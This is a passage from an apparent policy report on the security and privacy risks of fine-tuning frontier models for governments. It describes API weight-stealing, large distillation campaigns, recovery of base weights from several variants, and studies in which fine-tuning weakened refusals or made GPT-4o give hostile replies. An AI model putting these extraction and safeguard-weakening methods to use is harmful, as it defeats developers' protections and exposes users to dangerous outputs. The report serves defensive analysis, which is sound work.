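Differential privacy is the main technical protection, and it limits how much any one record can affect the finished weights. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definition. Let $M$ be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ by one record. Then $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

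$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that training would probably have produced much the same weights without the record. $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure.

To apply this to membership inference, let $S$ be the set of models that would lead an attacker to conclude that a record was in the training data. The attacker's hit rate is then at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false-alarm rate, plus $\delta$. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and negligible $\delta$, the limit is about 2.7 per cent for $\varepsilon = 1$ and 20 per cent for $\varepsilon = 3$. For $\varepsilon = 8$, the guarantee allows almost perfect detection. The 17.6 per cent for LoRA on Llama 2 is below the limit for $\varepsilon = 3$, but it is the result of one attack, while the limit applies to every possible attack, including future ones.

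The guarantee also holds against a thief who has the weights. No later computation on the result, such as merging or compressing the adapter, can weaken it unless that computation uses the private data again. Output filters don't give this protection, because a thief can run the model without them.

The usual method changes each step of training. The computer works out separately how each example $i$ would change the weights, a list of numbers called the gradient $g_i$. It shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit $C$, adds the gradients up, and adds random noise before updating the weights:

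$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples in the step and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. Shrinking limits each record's effect, and the noise hides what remains.

Both operations discard information that training would otherwise use. In *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) say that models learn more slowly from the same data and end up less accurate. They tried to reduce these effects by having a second system adjust the shrinking and the noise during training, on models of up to 7 billion weights. *DP-SelFT* (2026) still describes a substantial loss of quality as common. No single percentage would be useful to a ministry, because the loss depends on the task, the amount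 of data and the choice of $\varepsilon$.

Some of the loss is intended, because a model that has learned almost nothing from any single record can't answer questions about individual case files. Private training suits a government that wants its variant to learn the style of its administrative letters or the typical course of a benefits appeal. If officials need the contents of particular files, a document library with access controls is the better tool, even though retrieval added little to legal reasoning in the German tests.

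The guarantee is also narrower than a state might assume, because it covers one record, which may not contain everything about a person. If a defendant appears in ten files and the training gives $\varepsilon = 1$ for each file, the guarantee for the defendant weakens to roughly $\varepsilon = 10$, which is almost worthless. The developer can treat all of a person's files as one record, but then has to add more noise or use less of each person's data. A diplomatic position that appears in a thousand cables gets practically no protection, because the method is designed to let models learn what many records have in common.

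### When the weights count as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people and exempts anonymous information. Developers would like trained weights to count as anonymous, since they contain no readable list of names. The leading guidance is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities. In response to a question from the Irish authority, the Board said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that authorities must judge each model separately.

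A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely, for every person in the training data, that anyone will extract personal data about them directly from the model or obtain it by asking the model questions, intentionally or not. Authorities must consider all the means that the model's holder or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including after an accidental disclosure of the model. An internal model that only employees can reach may need less testing than a public one. A model designed to give out information about the people in its training data can't be anonymous, so a variant built to answer questions about named patients would not qualify.

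This is a hard standard for a national variant to meet. Filtering the answers may help keep queries from revealing personal data, but it does nothing against direct extraction. The Board accepts successful tests as evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested, so Wang and Li's near-zero rates would not be enough to show that a variant meets the standard. The Board does list differential privacy among the measures that authorities should consider. If the developer or ministry can't document effective measures, the authority may find a breach of the GDPR on that ground alone.

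The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025 that the same data could be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) took the ruling into account in new draft guidelines, according to Malta's data protection authority (IDPC, *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI*, 2026). The EDPB accepted comments on the draft until 30 October 2026 and does not appear to have adopted a final version.

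If a variant's weights are personal data for the ministry, they are also personal data for the cloud company that stores them on its behalf, even though the company can't match the variant's answers to a patient register that only the ministry has. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) require a company that processes data on another organisation's behalf to judge whether the data are personal from that organisation's point of view.

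Under the draft, whether data counts as personal also depends on how well it is secured. The ability of rogue employees, cybercriminals and foreign intelligence agencies to identify people may count, and a ban in a contract does not count as a legal prohibition. In one of the EDPB's examples, a media company can't treat the data it shares as anonymous because hackers could intercept it and steal the identifying information from the company's outdated servers. By the same reasoning, a poorly guarded variant may be personal data even if the same weights would not be in a better-protected building.

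Theft could then trigger a reporting duty under the GDPR that California's frontier-AI law does not impose. An organisation normally has 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to its data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A European ministry might therefore have to report the theft of its variant because it contains patient data, even where no law required a report about the frontier model. The GDPR doesn't cover state secrets that don't concern identifiable people, such as a draft budget.

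*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that EU member states agreed on 21 October 2026 on a negotiating position that would loosen the rules on using personal data for AI training. Permission to train on the data would not make the resulting weights anonymous.

Courts are considering a similar question for copyrighted archives. In a case between the German music rights society GEMA and the AI company Suno, a Munich court held that memorised songs are copies inside the model, and compared the weights to a compressed music file. One of the infringements it found was reproduction in the model in Germany, so where a variant is stored could matter. A British court had reached the opposite view of trained models, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The Court of Justice may not resolve the matter soon, because Szpunar (2026),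 in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised it to treat the questions about training in its first generative AI case as hypothetical.

### Deleting what a model has learned

When a contract ends, the developer can return or delete the files the state supplied, but the tuned weights still retain what they absorbed from them. A deletion clause therefore needs to name the adapters, merged files, backups and intermediate versions saved during training, as well as the original documents. It should also name any smaller models distilled from the variant, because they may have learned some of the same data from the variant's answers.

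With a separate adapter, the developer can delete one small file and the base model keeps running for everyone else. A merged variant has to be replaced at every site, which may mean sending a technician to a building with no internet connection. The developer can still remove the data by going back to the untouched base model, but loses all the national training.

Removing one person's record is harder, since it is spread across the whole change $\Delta$. The reliable method is to discard $\Delta$ and repeat the tuning without the record. In the earlier example of a ministry that tunes on 10 billion tokens, full fine-tuning took $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations. If an H100 GPU manages $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, repeating it takes

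$$\frac{6 \times 10^{21}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 3{,}600} \approx 4{,}200 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

or about 16 hours on 256 GPUs, and somewhat less for an adapter. This is affordable once, though a ministry could not do it after every complaint and would have to collect requests and retrain periodically. Any later tuning built on top of the old variant must be repeated as well. A separate adapter for each archive would limit the work to one archive at a time.

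The problem is far worse if the developer included the records in the original training of its next global model. In the same example, repeating that training would take more than 8,000 times as much computation, and every customer would be using the affected weights in the meantime. So although this arrangement worked well for Icelandic grammar, it is a bad one for health records.

Training the model further to make it forget is cheaper but unreliable. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember* (2025) reports that, after three more passes of tuning on other data, code models no longer reproduced about 30 per cent of the samples that researchers had previously extracted from them. The share of software licences that one model could reproduce fell from 69 to 6 per cent, but files that mainly held data were more persistent. Text that a model no longer reproduces may also still be stored in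 its weights. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) treats it as well established that fine-tuning on new data can make a model reproduce memorised text again.

European authorities can order an organisation to erase unlawfully processed data, the whole training set or, if proportionate, the model itself. The EDPB lets them consider retraining as a remedy when they decide what is proportionate. An order to destroy a national adapter would be much easier to justify than one to destroy a frontier model that hundreds of millions of people use. A ministry that runs a variant someone else tuned should check where the training data came from, since the authority may ask whether it checked. But an order cannot erase a stolen copy, so a state should decide before training begins what data to leave out.

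## What fine-tuning through a service reveals about the base model

A state that hands over its archive risks exposing its secrets, and the developer worries about revealing its own to the state. When the developer tunes a model in its own service, the ministry never receives $\theta_{\text{base}}$ or $\Delta$, but it might still infer something valuable about the base model from the tuned model's behavior.

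"Leaking the base model" could mean losing any of five things: the weights, the architecture (how many weights there are and how they fit together), the abilities, the text used in the original training, or the safeguards. Any paying customer can learn something about most of these by asking the model questions. Fine-tuning access is a separate security problem only where it adds to what customers can learn that way.

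| What could leak | Through ordinary paid access | What tuning adds |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One layer of two OpenAI models in 2024, before providers changed their interfaces | Almost nothing, if the service keeps its gradients and adapters to itself |
| Architecture | The width of three OpenAI models in 2024 | Almost nothing |
| Abilities | A great deal, through distillation | Answers in a form the customer chooses, and a lawful reason for heavy use |
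| Original training text | Fragments | More fragments |
| Safeguards | Users can sometimes talk a model out of a refusal | Weaker refusals, sometimes without anyone intending it |

### Weights and architecture

The best evidence that an interface can leak weights comes from *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024), which recovered the last layer of two commercial language models by querying them.

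Customers see the output of that layer almost directly. The earlier layers turn the text into a list of $h$ numbers, $g$, where $h$ is the model's width. The last layer is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and it turns $g$ into a score for every token:

$$s = W_{\text{out}}\, g$$

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. The first Llama models, for example, have 32,000 tokens and widths from 4,096 to 8,192. Each list of scores from these models has 32,000 entries, but it is always a weighted sum of the same $h$ columns of $W_{\text{out}}$, where $h$ is the width. If an attacker collects the lists for many random texts, the first $h$ will be independent and every later one will be a combination of those, so the attacker can find the width by counting the independent lists. On an open model with a width of 2,048, the team's estimate was off by one.

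An attacker can also recover the layer itself from the same lists, up to an unknown $h \times h$ matrix $G$. The result, $W_{\text{out}}G$, is the layer in different coordinates, so the attacker can't use it directly with the rest of the model.

Commercial services gave probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but they also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for instance to ban a word. Carlini and colleagues raised the scores of different tokens until the service showed them, then corrected for the increase to reconstruct the full list of scores. For less than $20 they recovered the entire last layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, and learned that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. For less than $200 they found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo. They estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000, but didn't do so. OpenAI had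 approved the extraction, and the team deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive.

This was a real theft of weights, but only of a small share of them. In the Llama model with 65 billion weights, the last layer has $8{,}192 \times 32{,}000$ numbers, about 0.4 per cent of the total. Older methods can reconstruct small networks completely, but Carlini and colleagues list several reasons why those methods fail on language models, including the models' size, the low precision of the published scores, and components such as attention, which relates each token to the others.

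The amount of text needed is less of an obstacle than it looks. A trillion weights at one byte each hold $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits, and one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. If the weights can't be compressed, exact reconstruction from text alone needs at least

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{\log_2 100{,}000} \approx 4.8 \times 10^{11} \text{ tokens}$$

Real answers are predictable, so each carries far fewer bits, and the true figure would be much higher. But large-scale copiers already try to buy trillions of tokens. They still can't get the weights because nobody appears to have published a way to solve for the layers before the last one.

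Fine-tuning looks as though it should help, because the service has to compute gradients. For a small two-layer network, gradients are enough to steal the model almost bit for bit, according to earlier work that Carlini and colleagues cite. But a tuning service uses its gradients inside the developer's machines and doesn't return them. The customer usually sees only the training loss, an average of how improbable the model found the example answers:

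$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{earlier text};\ \theta)$$

This figure reveals a little about the probabilities that providers began to guard in 2024, but it is one average over $T$ tokens, and the customer has to pay for a training job to get it. A cautious developer could round it.

Fine-tuning also doesn't expose new parts of the model. An adapter usually leaves $W_{\text{out}}$ unchanged, so the variant's scores are linear combinations of the same columns as the base model's. An attacker can therefore recover the base model's width and last layer as easily from the variant as from the base model itself. A developer that restricted detailed scores on its general service but left them available in a national deployment would expose this information again.

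Later research on tuned models supports keeping detailed scores away from customers. *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?* (Yao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse problem, in which the base model is public and the adapter is secret. The method sends the same texts to the tuned service and to a separate copy of the base, then compares the scores. On small classification models, it often identified the adapter's type, in 21 of 24 trials on one model and 8 of 12 on another. The adapter's rank was harder to identify, with 8 of 9 correct in two settings and 4 of 9 in a third. When the service returned only a label or ordinary generated text, the method did little better than chance.

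Knowing the structure didn't help Yao and colleagues copy the adapter either. A substitute built on the guessed structure was right 36 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for one they distilled first and then turned into an adapter. A ministry that tunes a closed model is in a worse position than they were, because it can't run the base model itself. It would be in a far better position if it held the weights of several variants, but a tuning service doesn't provide any weights.

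### Abilities

A competitor can copy much of what a model does without recovering a single weight. Distillation adjusts the weights $\phi$ of the competitor's own model, the student, to make the teacher's answers $y$ to a set of questions $x$ more likely:

$$\min_{\phi}\; -\sum_{(x,\,y)} \log p(y \mid x;\ \phi)$$

The formula doesn't involve the teacher's weights or architecture, so keeping them secret doesn't prevent copying. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) showed this with commercial embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere, which turn a text into a list of numbers that search software can compare. Small open models were trained on texts paired with the lists that the commercial models returned through their ordinary paid interface, and learned to mimic those models closely at low cost.

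People who copy current language models most want the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. A student model trained only on answers has to infer how the teacher model reached them. Developers now hide or summarise this reasoning. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that Google probably stopped showing Gemini's reasoning for fear of distillation.

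The known campaigns are enormous. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. In June, Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, reported a larger case. By September the company had traced further campaigns to seven laboratories, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives counts for five:

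| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These counts overstate the amount of training data. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers, and Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of those exchanges. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. The counts also leave out some copying, since SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors who had logged other people's conversations.

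OpenAI and Google describe similar attacks. In a February memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using disguised methods to extract results from American models, according to Taipei Times (2026). The Decoder reports that one campaign against Google's Gemini sent more than 100,000 requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes an attempt since early July to extract hidden reasoning. Distillation requires only ordinary interactions with a model, and the operators used these to manipulate it without breaking encryption or entering a database.

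How much a student model gains is less well documented than how much text copiers take. The clearest figures come from Anthropic's own test, reported in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026). A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8 per cent. Hiding the full reasoning therefore lowered the student's score by 8.6 points. The student's total gain from Claude is a different figure, which depends on its score before the training.

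Even the summaries left the student with a high score, and further training may close the gap. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that students which then practised on tasks and were rewarded for success improved as much from easily obtained data as from full hidden reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) measures success by how much data copiers can harvest, and its early evidence puts the reduction at 90 to 99 per cent. That reduction is valuable, but it may hinder copiers less than the figure suggests if they can do without the best data.

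Tuning access could make the teacher model more useful for training a student model. A customer can train a variant to explain its answers at length and in a fixed format, which suits a student's training set. Tuning might also weaken the training that keeps the model from revealing its hidden reasoning, as it can weaken refusals. Nobody appears to have measured how either effect changes what a student learns. Most national tuning is also narrow. A variant adapted to Estonian classrooms would teach a student more about Estonian classrooms than the general model would, but not more about writing software. For the abilities that copiers have targeted, such as programming and the use of software tools, tuning adds only modestly to what they can already extract from the general model, which remains on sale.

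### Whether a national partner could copy unnoticed

A national partnership may help someone copy a model more by giving them an innocent explanation for heavy traffic than by letting them fine-tune it. To detect copying, Anthropic looks for very large volumes of requests concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that would make good training data. A ministry that runs every permit application through the same long instruction produces the first two signs in ordinary use.

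Copying campaigns are also comparable in volume to ordinary government use. If 100,000 civil servants each asked 20 questions a day, the government would send 2 million daily. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million a day. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would be less than a tenth of one day's government use, and someone copying the model could spread that many over a year.

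Anthropic describes a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests to make the distillation harder to detect. A government could hide distillation better among its own genuine questions, because investigators would have no false identities or stolen credit cards to start from. In some arrangements the developer couldn't look at the traffic. Microsoft doesn't pass customers' prompts to OpenAI, and a sealed server in a ministry is built partly to keep the ministry's questions private.

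The defences also give governments reason to ask the developer for exceptions. 许 reports that Anthropic's filter against reasoning extraction wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests. That rate is excellent for a public service, but if officials ask 2 million questions a day, the filter could still wrongly block up to 2,000 questions daily. A government might reasonably ask the developer to relax the filter, or to show the full reasoning so that officials can check how the model reached a decision about a citizen. Showing the full reasoning would hand over the data that copiers value most.

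However, a state is much easier to punish than a fake account. When Anthropic bans an anonymous account, a new one takes its place, but a national partner has signed a contract under its own name and can't come back under another. If banned, it would lose a variant that its offices had come to rely on. The contract can forbid training other models on the variant's answers, require logs, and let the developer or an auditor inspect them. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, instead of banning them one at a time, and with a national partner the organisation is already known.

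This is a good reason to expect that most governments won't risk it. But a penalty deters only if someone might notice the offence, and the reply doesn't make copying easier to detect. Enforcement is also harder against a state than against an ordinary customer. Anthropic gave up a meaningful amount of revenue by turning copiers away, trillions of tokens' worth by 许's account, and it was right to. Cutting off a government that also invests in the developer or hosts its data centres would cost much more, and the evidence would usually be statistical.

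A determined state can also use the same resellers as the Chinese laboratories, where it has no contract to break and risks losing only its accounts. While that route was easy, a partnership added little. If the new defences really have cut anonymous harvesting by 90 per cent or more, trusted access becomes relatively more attractive, and developers should expect some copiers to seek it. Copiers have already exploited special programmes. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters used those routes most.

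A third party is more likely than the government to copy the model. Copiers use credentials stolen from legitimate organisations, and resellers save conversations without telling their users. A contractor that connects a ministry's offices to the model could log every answer and sell the collection. The ministry's contract wouldn't deter a thief who had its access key. The useful clauses therefore require separate keys for each agency, set usage limits based on each agency's real workload, ban undisclosed intermediaries, and oblige the ministry to help investigate changes in traffic. If a tax office started requesting 50,000 solved programming problems a night, for example, these clauses would let the developer ask the ministry for an explanation.

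### Text from the original training

A customer who gets a model to recite its original training text may obtain copyrighted books, people's contact details, or clues to what the developer trained on. Training a model to be a helpful assistant makes it less likely to recite that text, but fine-tuning can partly undo this effect.

A team led by Milad Nasr recovered thousands of training texts from ChatGPT with two methods. One used fine-tuning, and the other needed only ordinary questions. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) cites two other studies, from 2022 and 2025, in which attackers extracted personal information at higher rates from tuned models than from the untuned originals.

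It is difficult to say how much higher the rate would be for a frontier model. To prove that a model has recited its training text, a researcher needs to know what that text contained, and the developers of most leading models don't disclose it. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) instead plants phone numbers in the tuning data and checks whether the model repeats them. This is a sound way to measure how tuning data leaks, but it doesn't measure leakage of text from the original training. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) has the same limitation. It found that ordinary tuning raised every measure of extraction, but the text that leaked was the customer's own examples.

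The evidence therefore supports the claim that tuning can make a model recite more of its original training text, but not an estimate of how much more. A developer should assume that a tuning customer can get more of this text than an ordinary user can. The damage to the developer is mostly legal and commercial. A few thousand recovered passages could support a copyright claim, but they are too small a part of a training set with trillions of tokens for anyone to rebuild the model from them.

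The risk looks different if a country gives its records to the developer for the next global model instead of asking for a separate variant, because every other country will then be tuning weights trained on those records. A foreign ministry with a tuning account might extract more of them than it could by prompting the general model.

### Safeguards

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and this can weaken the refusals the model learned in training, even when the tuning data are harmless. It does not directly change the developer's safeguards outside the weights, which are filters that check questions and answers, usage monitoring, and the power to close an account.

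Nothing mysterious has to happen for this to occur. Tuning looks for the change that best fits the new examples:

$$\Delta = \arg\min_{\Delta}\; L_{\text{national}}(\theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta)$$

This expression does not reward the model for continuing to refuse. If a change makes the model better at answering letters from citizens but also more compliant in general, nothing in the expression penalizes the added compliance. The model that lost reading comprehension during training on Armenian news had a similar problem.

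In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service to tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instructions and answers that contained nothing intentionally harmful. The share of harmful requests that the model went along with rose from about one in twenty to about three in ten. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on a narrow set of flawed programming answers, which weren't harmless themselves. The tuned model gave hostile or dangerous replies to about a fifth of a small set of unrelated questions, while the untuned model gave practically none.

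Both teams studied models that are now old, and the percentages may be very different for current ones. OpenAI has also had several years to improve its checks. But screening the training data is not enough by itself, because in an October 2026 experiment Anthropic produced data that passed a safety screen and still made a small model misbehave.

Fine-tuning gives a customer the most beyond ordinary access when it weakens the model's refusals. Weaker refusals expose dangerous knowledge that the base model already had and that the developer had trained it to withhold. An ordinary user has to get around the refusals in each conversation, whereas everyone who uses a tuned variant gets the weaker ones. A health ministry could weaken refusals by accident, by tuning on a harmless set of medical questions, and not find out until a user asked for something the model should have refused.

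Service-based tuning at least lets the developer respond. The developer can test the variant with the same dangerous requests as the general model before anyone uses it, mix examples of proper refusals into the ministry's data, and keep its outside filters on. Microsoft already tests tuned models on Azure and can refuse to deploy them. If a problem appears later, the developer can withdraw the variant within minutes.

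Some evidence suggests that stronger safeguards on a hosted model hinder determined opponents. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up when Fable's cyber safeguards got in the way, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model, whose safeguards it considered weaker. A national variant with relaxed filters could become the next easy target, even if the country that ordered it had no interest in hacking.

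A distilled copy gains the original model's abilities without those safeguards. Anthropic found that a student model can acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about either subject, because it learns the teacher's general reasoning skill. Removing weapons-related questions from a government's logs would therefore not make the logs safe to sell. A contractor who sold a year of detailed answers about engineering permits could still help a buyer build a more capable model, and the buyer would decide which requests that model refused.

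## Recovering the base model from several variants

A tuning service never gives its customers weights, but some other arrangements put a merged variant on a government's own machines. Anyone who could read several merged variants of the same base might be able to calculate the base model's weights from them. Horwitz and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 with a method called Spectral DeTuning, which uses only the variants' weights.

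### Why the variants give the base away

Suppose a base model has only three weights, (4, 7, 2), and the developer makes three national variants by changing one weight in each: (4, 7, 9), (4, 1, 2) and (5, 7, 2). Someone who has only the variants can recover the base by taking the most common value in each position, which gives (4, 7, 2).

Two variants would not be enough. The variants (4, 7, 9) and (4, 1, 2) could both come from either (4, 7, 2) or (4, 1, 9), since each of these differs from both variants in one place. The third variant, (5, 7, 2), rules out (4, 1, 9) because the two differ in all three places. Averaging the three variants doesn't work either. It gives about (4.3, 5, 4.3), which is wrong in all three places, because averaging spreads the changes out instead of removing them.

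A real adapter changes nearly every number in a matrix, so a vote on each number would fail. But a low-rank change combines only a few independent directions. If $W$ is a matrix in the base model and $M_i$ is country $i$'s change to it, the merged variant contains

$$W_i = W + M_i, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(M_i) \le r$$

Subtracting one variant from another cancels the base and leaves $M_1 - M_2$, which has rank at most $2r$. In the earlier example, with an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix and rank-16 adapters, two variants differ in at most 32 of 8,192 directions. The recovery method searches for a single matrix $W$ that differs from each variant by a matrix of rank at most $r$.

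Two variants leave the base model ambiguous, since $W + M_1 + M_2$ fits them as well as $W$ does. In exact arithmetic, a third variant with unrelated changes normally rules out this alternative. Finding the base model in practice is harder than showing that only one fits, and Horwitz and colleagues used between 5 and 12 variants in their main experiments. They expect later methods to need fewer.

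Any change that all the variants share counts as part of the base. If the developer had also changed the first number to 6 in all three small models, the vote would return 6. Recovery therefore produces the last model the variants have in common, which may already include much of the developer's own tuning.

It is easy to check whether variants share a base model. When Horwitz and colleagues added a variant of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to a set made from version 1.5, it differed from the others in every direction. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) also reconstructs family trees of models from their weights. A thief can't combine variants of different base models, so five variants made from five successive releases would be no use for this attack.

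### What the experiments recovered

Horwitz and colleagues tested recovery on a vision transformer that classifies images, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. They collected 15 variants for each kind of tuning. They ran each experiment ten times, each time trying to recover the base model from a random few variants and comparing the result with the real base.

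Their error measure is the logarithm of a mean squared difference. The table converts it to show how many times smaller the typical error in a weight was for the recovered model than for a single variant, with both compared to the base model.

| Base model and tuning | Variants used | Average of the variants | Spectral DeTuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 5 | 2 times closer | About 500,000 times closer |
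| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | 2 times closer | About 300,000 times closer |
| Mistral-7B, supervised tuning | 12 | 2 times closer | About 8,000 times closer |
| Mistral-7B, preference tuning | 8 | 3 times closer | About 1 million times closer |

Spectral DeTuning's results commonly varied by a factor of up to about ten between trials, but even in the table row where it did worst, it did much better than averaging.

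The recovered models also behaved like the originals. On a scale of visible difference where 0 means identical, pictures from the averaged Stable Diffusion model scored 0.48 against the original's, and pictures from the recovered model scored 0.009. The variants in that test came from a public website and had not been made to suit the attack. The recovered Mistral models wrote text much closer in meaning to the original's than the variants did, though with supervised tuning the closeness varied widely from trial to trial. With preference tuning, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer, fewer than eight variants were enough to recover weights close to the original's, but the recovered model's text was still not close in meaning.

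Horwitz and colleagues trained each of the 15 Mistral variants in a group on a different random 80 per cent of the same dataset, rather than adapting them for different purposes. This suggests that a thief may not need variants from several countries. If a ministry periodically repeats its tuning from the base model to remove people's records, its backups could hold enough old versions for a thief to recover the base. If the ministry instead starts each update from the previous version, all the versions share the first one's changes, and a thief couldn't separate those from the base.

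Larger adapters make recovery harder. With five variants of the vision transformer, the attack worked almost perfectly at ranks 8 and 12, slightly less well at 16, and failed at 32. This could protect variants for languages that the base model barely covers, since the Tajik models in *Soro* used ranks of 64 and 128. (The Tajik developers also blended their tuned models with the original Gemma 3, but this shrinks the change without raising its rank.) Frontier models probably have wider matrices, though, so the attack could work at higher ranks. Mistral's adapters had rank 64 in a model 4,096 wide, the same proportion as rank 128 in one 8,192 wide. If recovery depends on that proportion, a dozen variants might be enough even for large language adapters.

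Using adapters of different sizes doesn't stop the attack either. It recovered the base from six Stable Diffusion variants with ranks from 8 to 100, though slightly less exactly, with a picture difference of 0.073 compared with 0.307 for averaging. Computing power is not much of an obstacle. A cluster of ordinary desktop GPUs can recover Mistral-7B in under five minutes, and each matrix can be recovered separately, so a bigger model mainly needs more machines.

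All of these models are small by the standards of 2026, and no test on a frontier model appears to have been published. Developers usually save weights at 16 bits or fewer, and the rounding adds small errors that aren't confined to a few directions. It is unclear how much these errors would make the recovery less accurate.

### Variants made by full fine-tuning

Spectral DeTuning works only if the fine-tuning was low-rank. Horwitz and colleagues say full fine-tuning is probably the hardest case and leave it unsolved. Nobody appears to have published a successful extension to it since.

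Later measurements help explain why. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after full fine-tuning, with the weights stored at 16 bits. Supervised tuning left only 0.6 to 18.8 per cent of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, left between 36 and 92 per cent unchanged. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also finds that reinforcement learning changes fewer weights. But *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that these changes are not low-rank. They used over 99 per cent of the available directions in the four models measured, so separating them by rank wouldn't work.

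A vote on each number, as in the three-weight example, looks more promising after reinforcement learning because many weights keep their original value, but it would restore only part of the base. Zhu and colleagues compared five reasoning models tuned from the same 1.5-billion-weight model and found that they changed the same weights more often than chance would predict. If every variant has changed a weight, none holds the original value for a vote to recover. The vote would work worst on the most precise files, because they record small changes that rounding would hide. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that training steps which changed fewer than 1 per cent of weights at 16 bits had changed nearly all of them at 32 bits.

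Averaging works with any kind of tuning, but it takes many variants. If the national changes are unrelated, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of variants, so a hundred variants would bring a thief only ten times closer to the base. Changes that the variants share wouldn't cancel.

Developers shouldn't treat full fine-tuning as a proven defence, because a better attack on it is still plausible. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) repairs damaged models by keeping the strongest directions of the tuning change and discarding the rest as collateral damage. The method needs the base model, so it isn't an attack, but it suggests that the useful part of a full fine-tuning change may be closer to low-rank than it appears from the raw numbers.

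### Defences since 2024

In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence against this attack. They hoped developers might find a way to train adapters so that the attack would require an impractical number of variants.

*LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tests a different defence against Spectral DeTuning. It moves the strongest few directions from each stored base matrix into the adapters, then keeps part of each adapter as a key in secure hardware. An authorised device recombines the parts and gets the original results with less than 1 per cent more computation. Without the keys, the model produces nonsense. On Stable Diffusion, the attack's error stayed high even as the number of variants grew.

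The defence has two weaknesses for national variants. First, a thief can retrain the damaged model instead of calculating the missing directions. The original Stable Diffusion scored 0.267 on how well its pictures matched their captions, and the stripped version scored 0.118. One pass of training on 100,000 samples raised the stripped version to 0.231, about three-quarters of the way back. Removing more directions slowed this recovery but also slowed the model. Second, the defence depends on secure hardware, and Ahn and colleagues exclude physical attacks and leaked keys from the threats they claim it resists. A government that owns the building could attempt the kind of physical attack that TEE.fail demonstrated.

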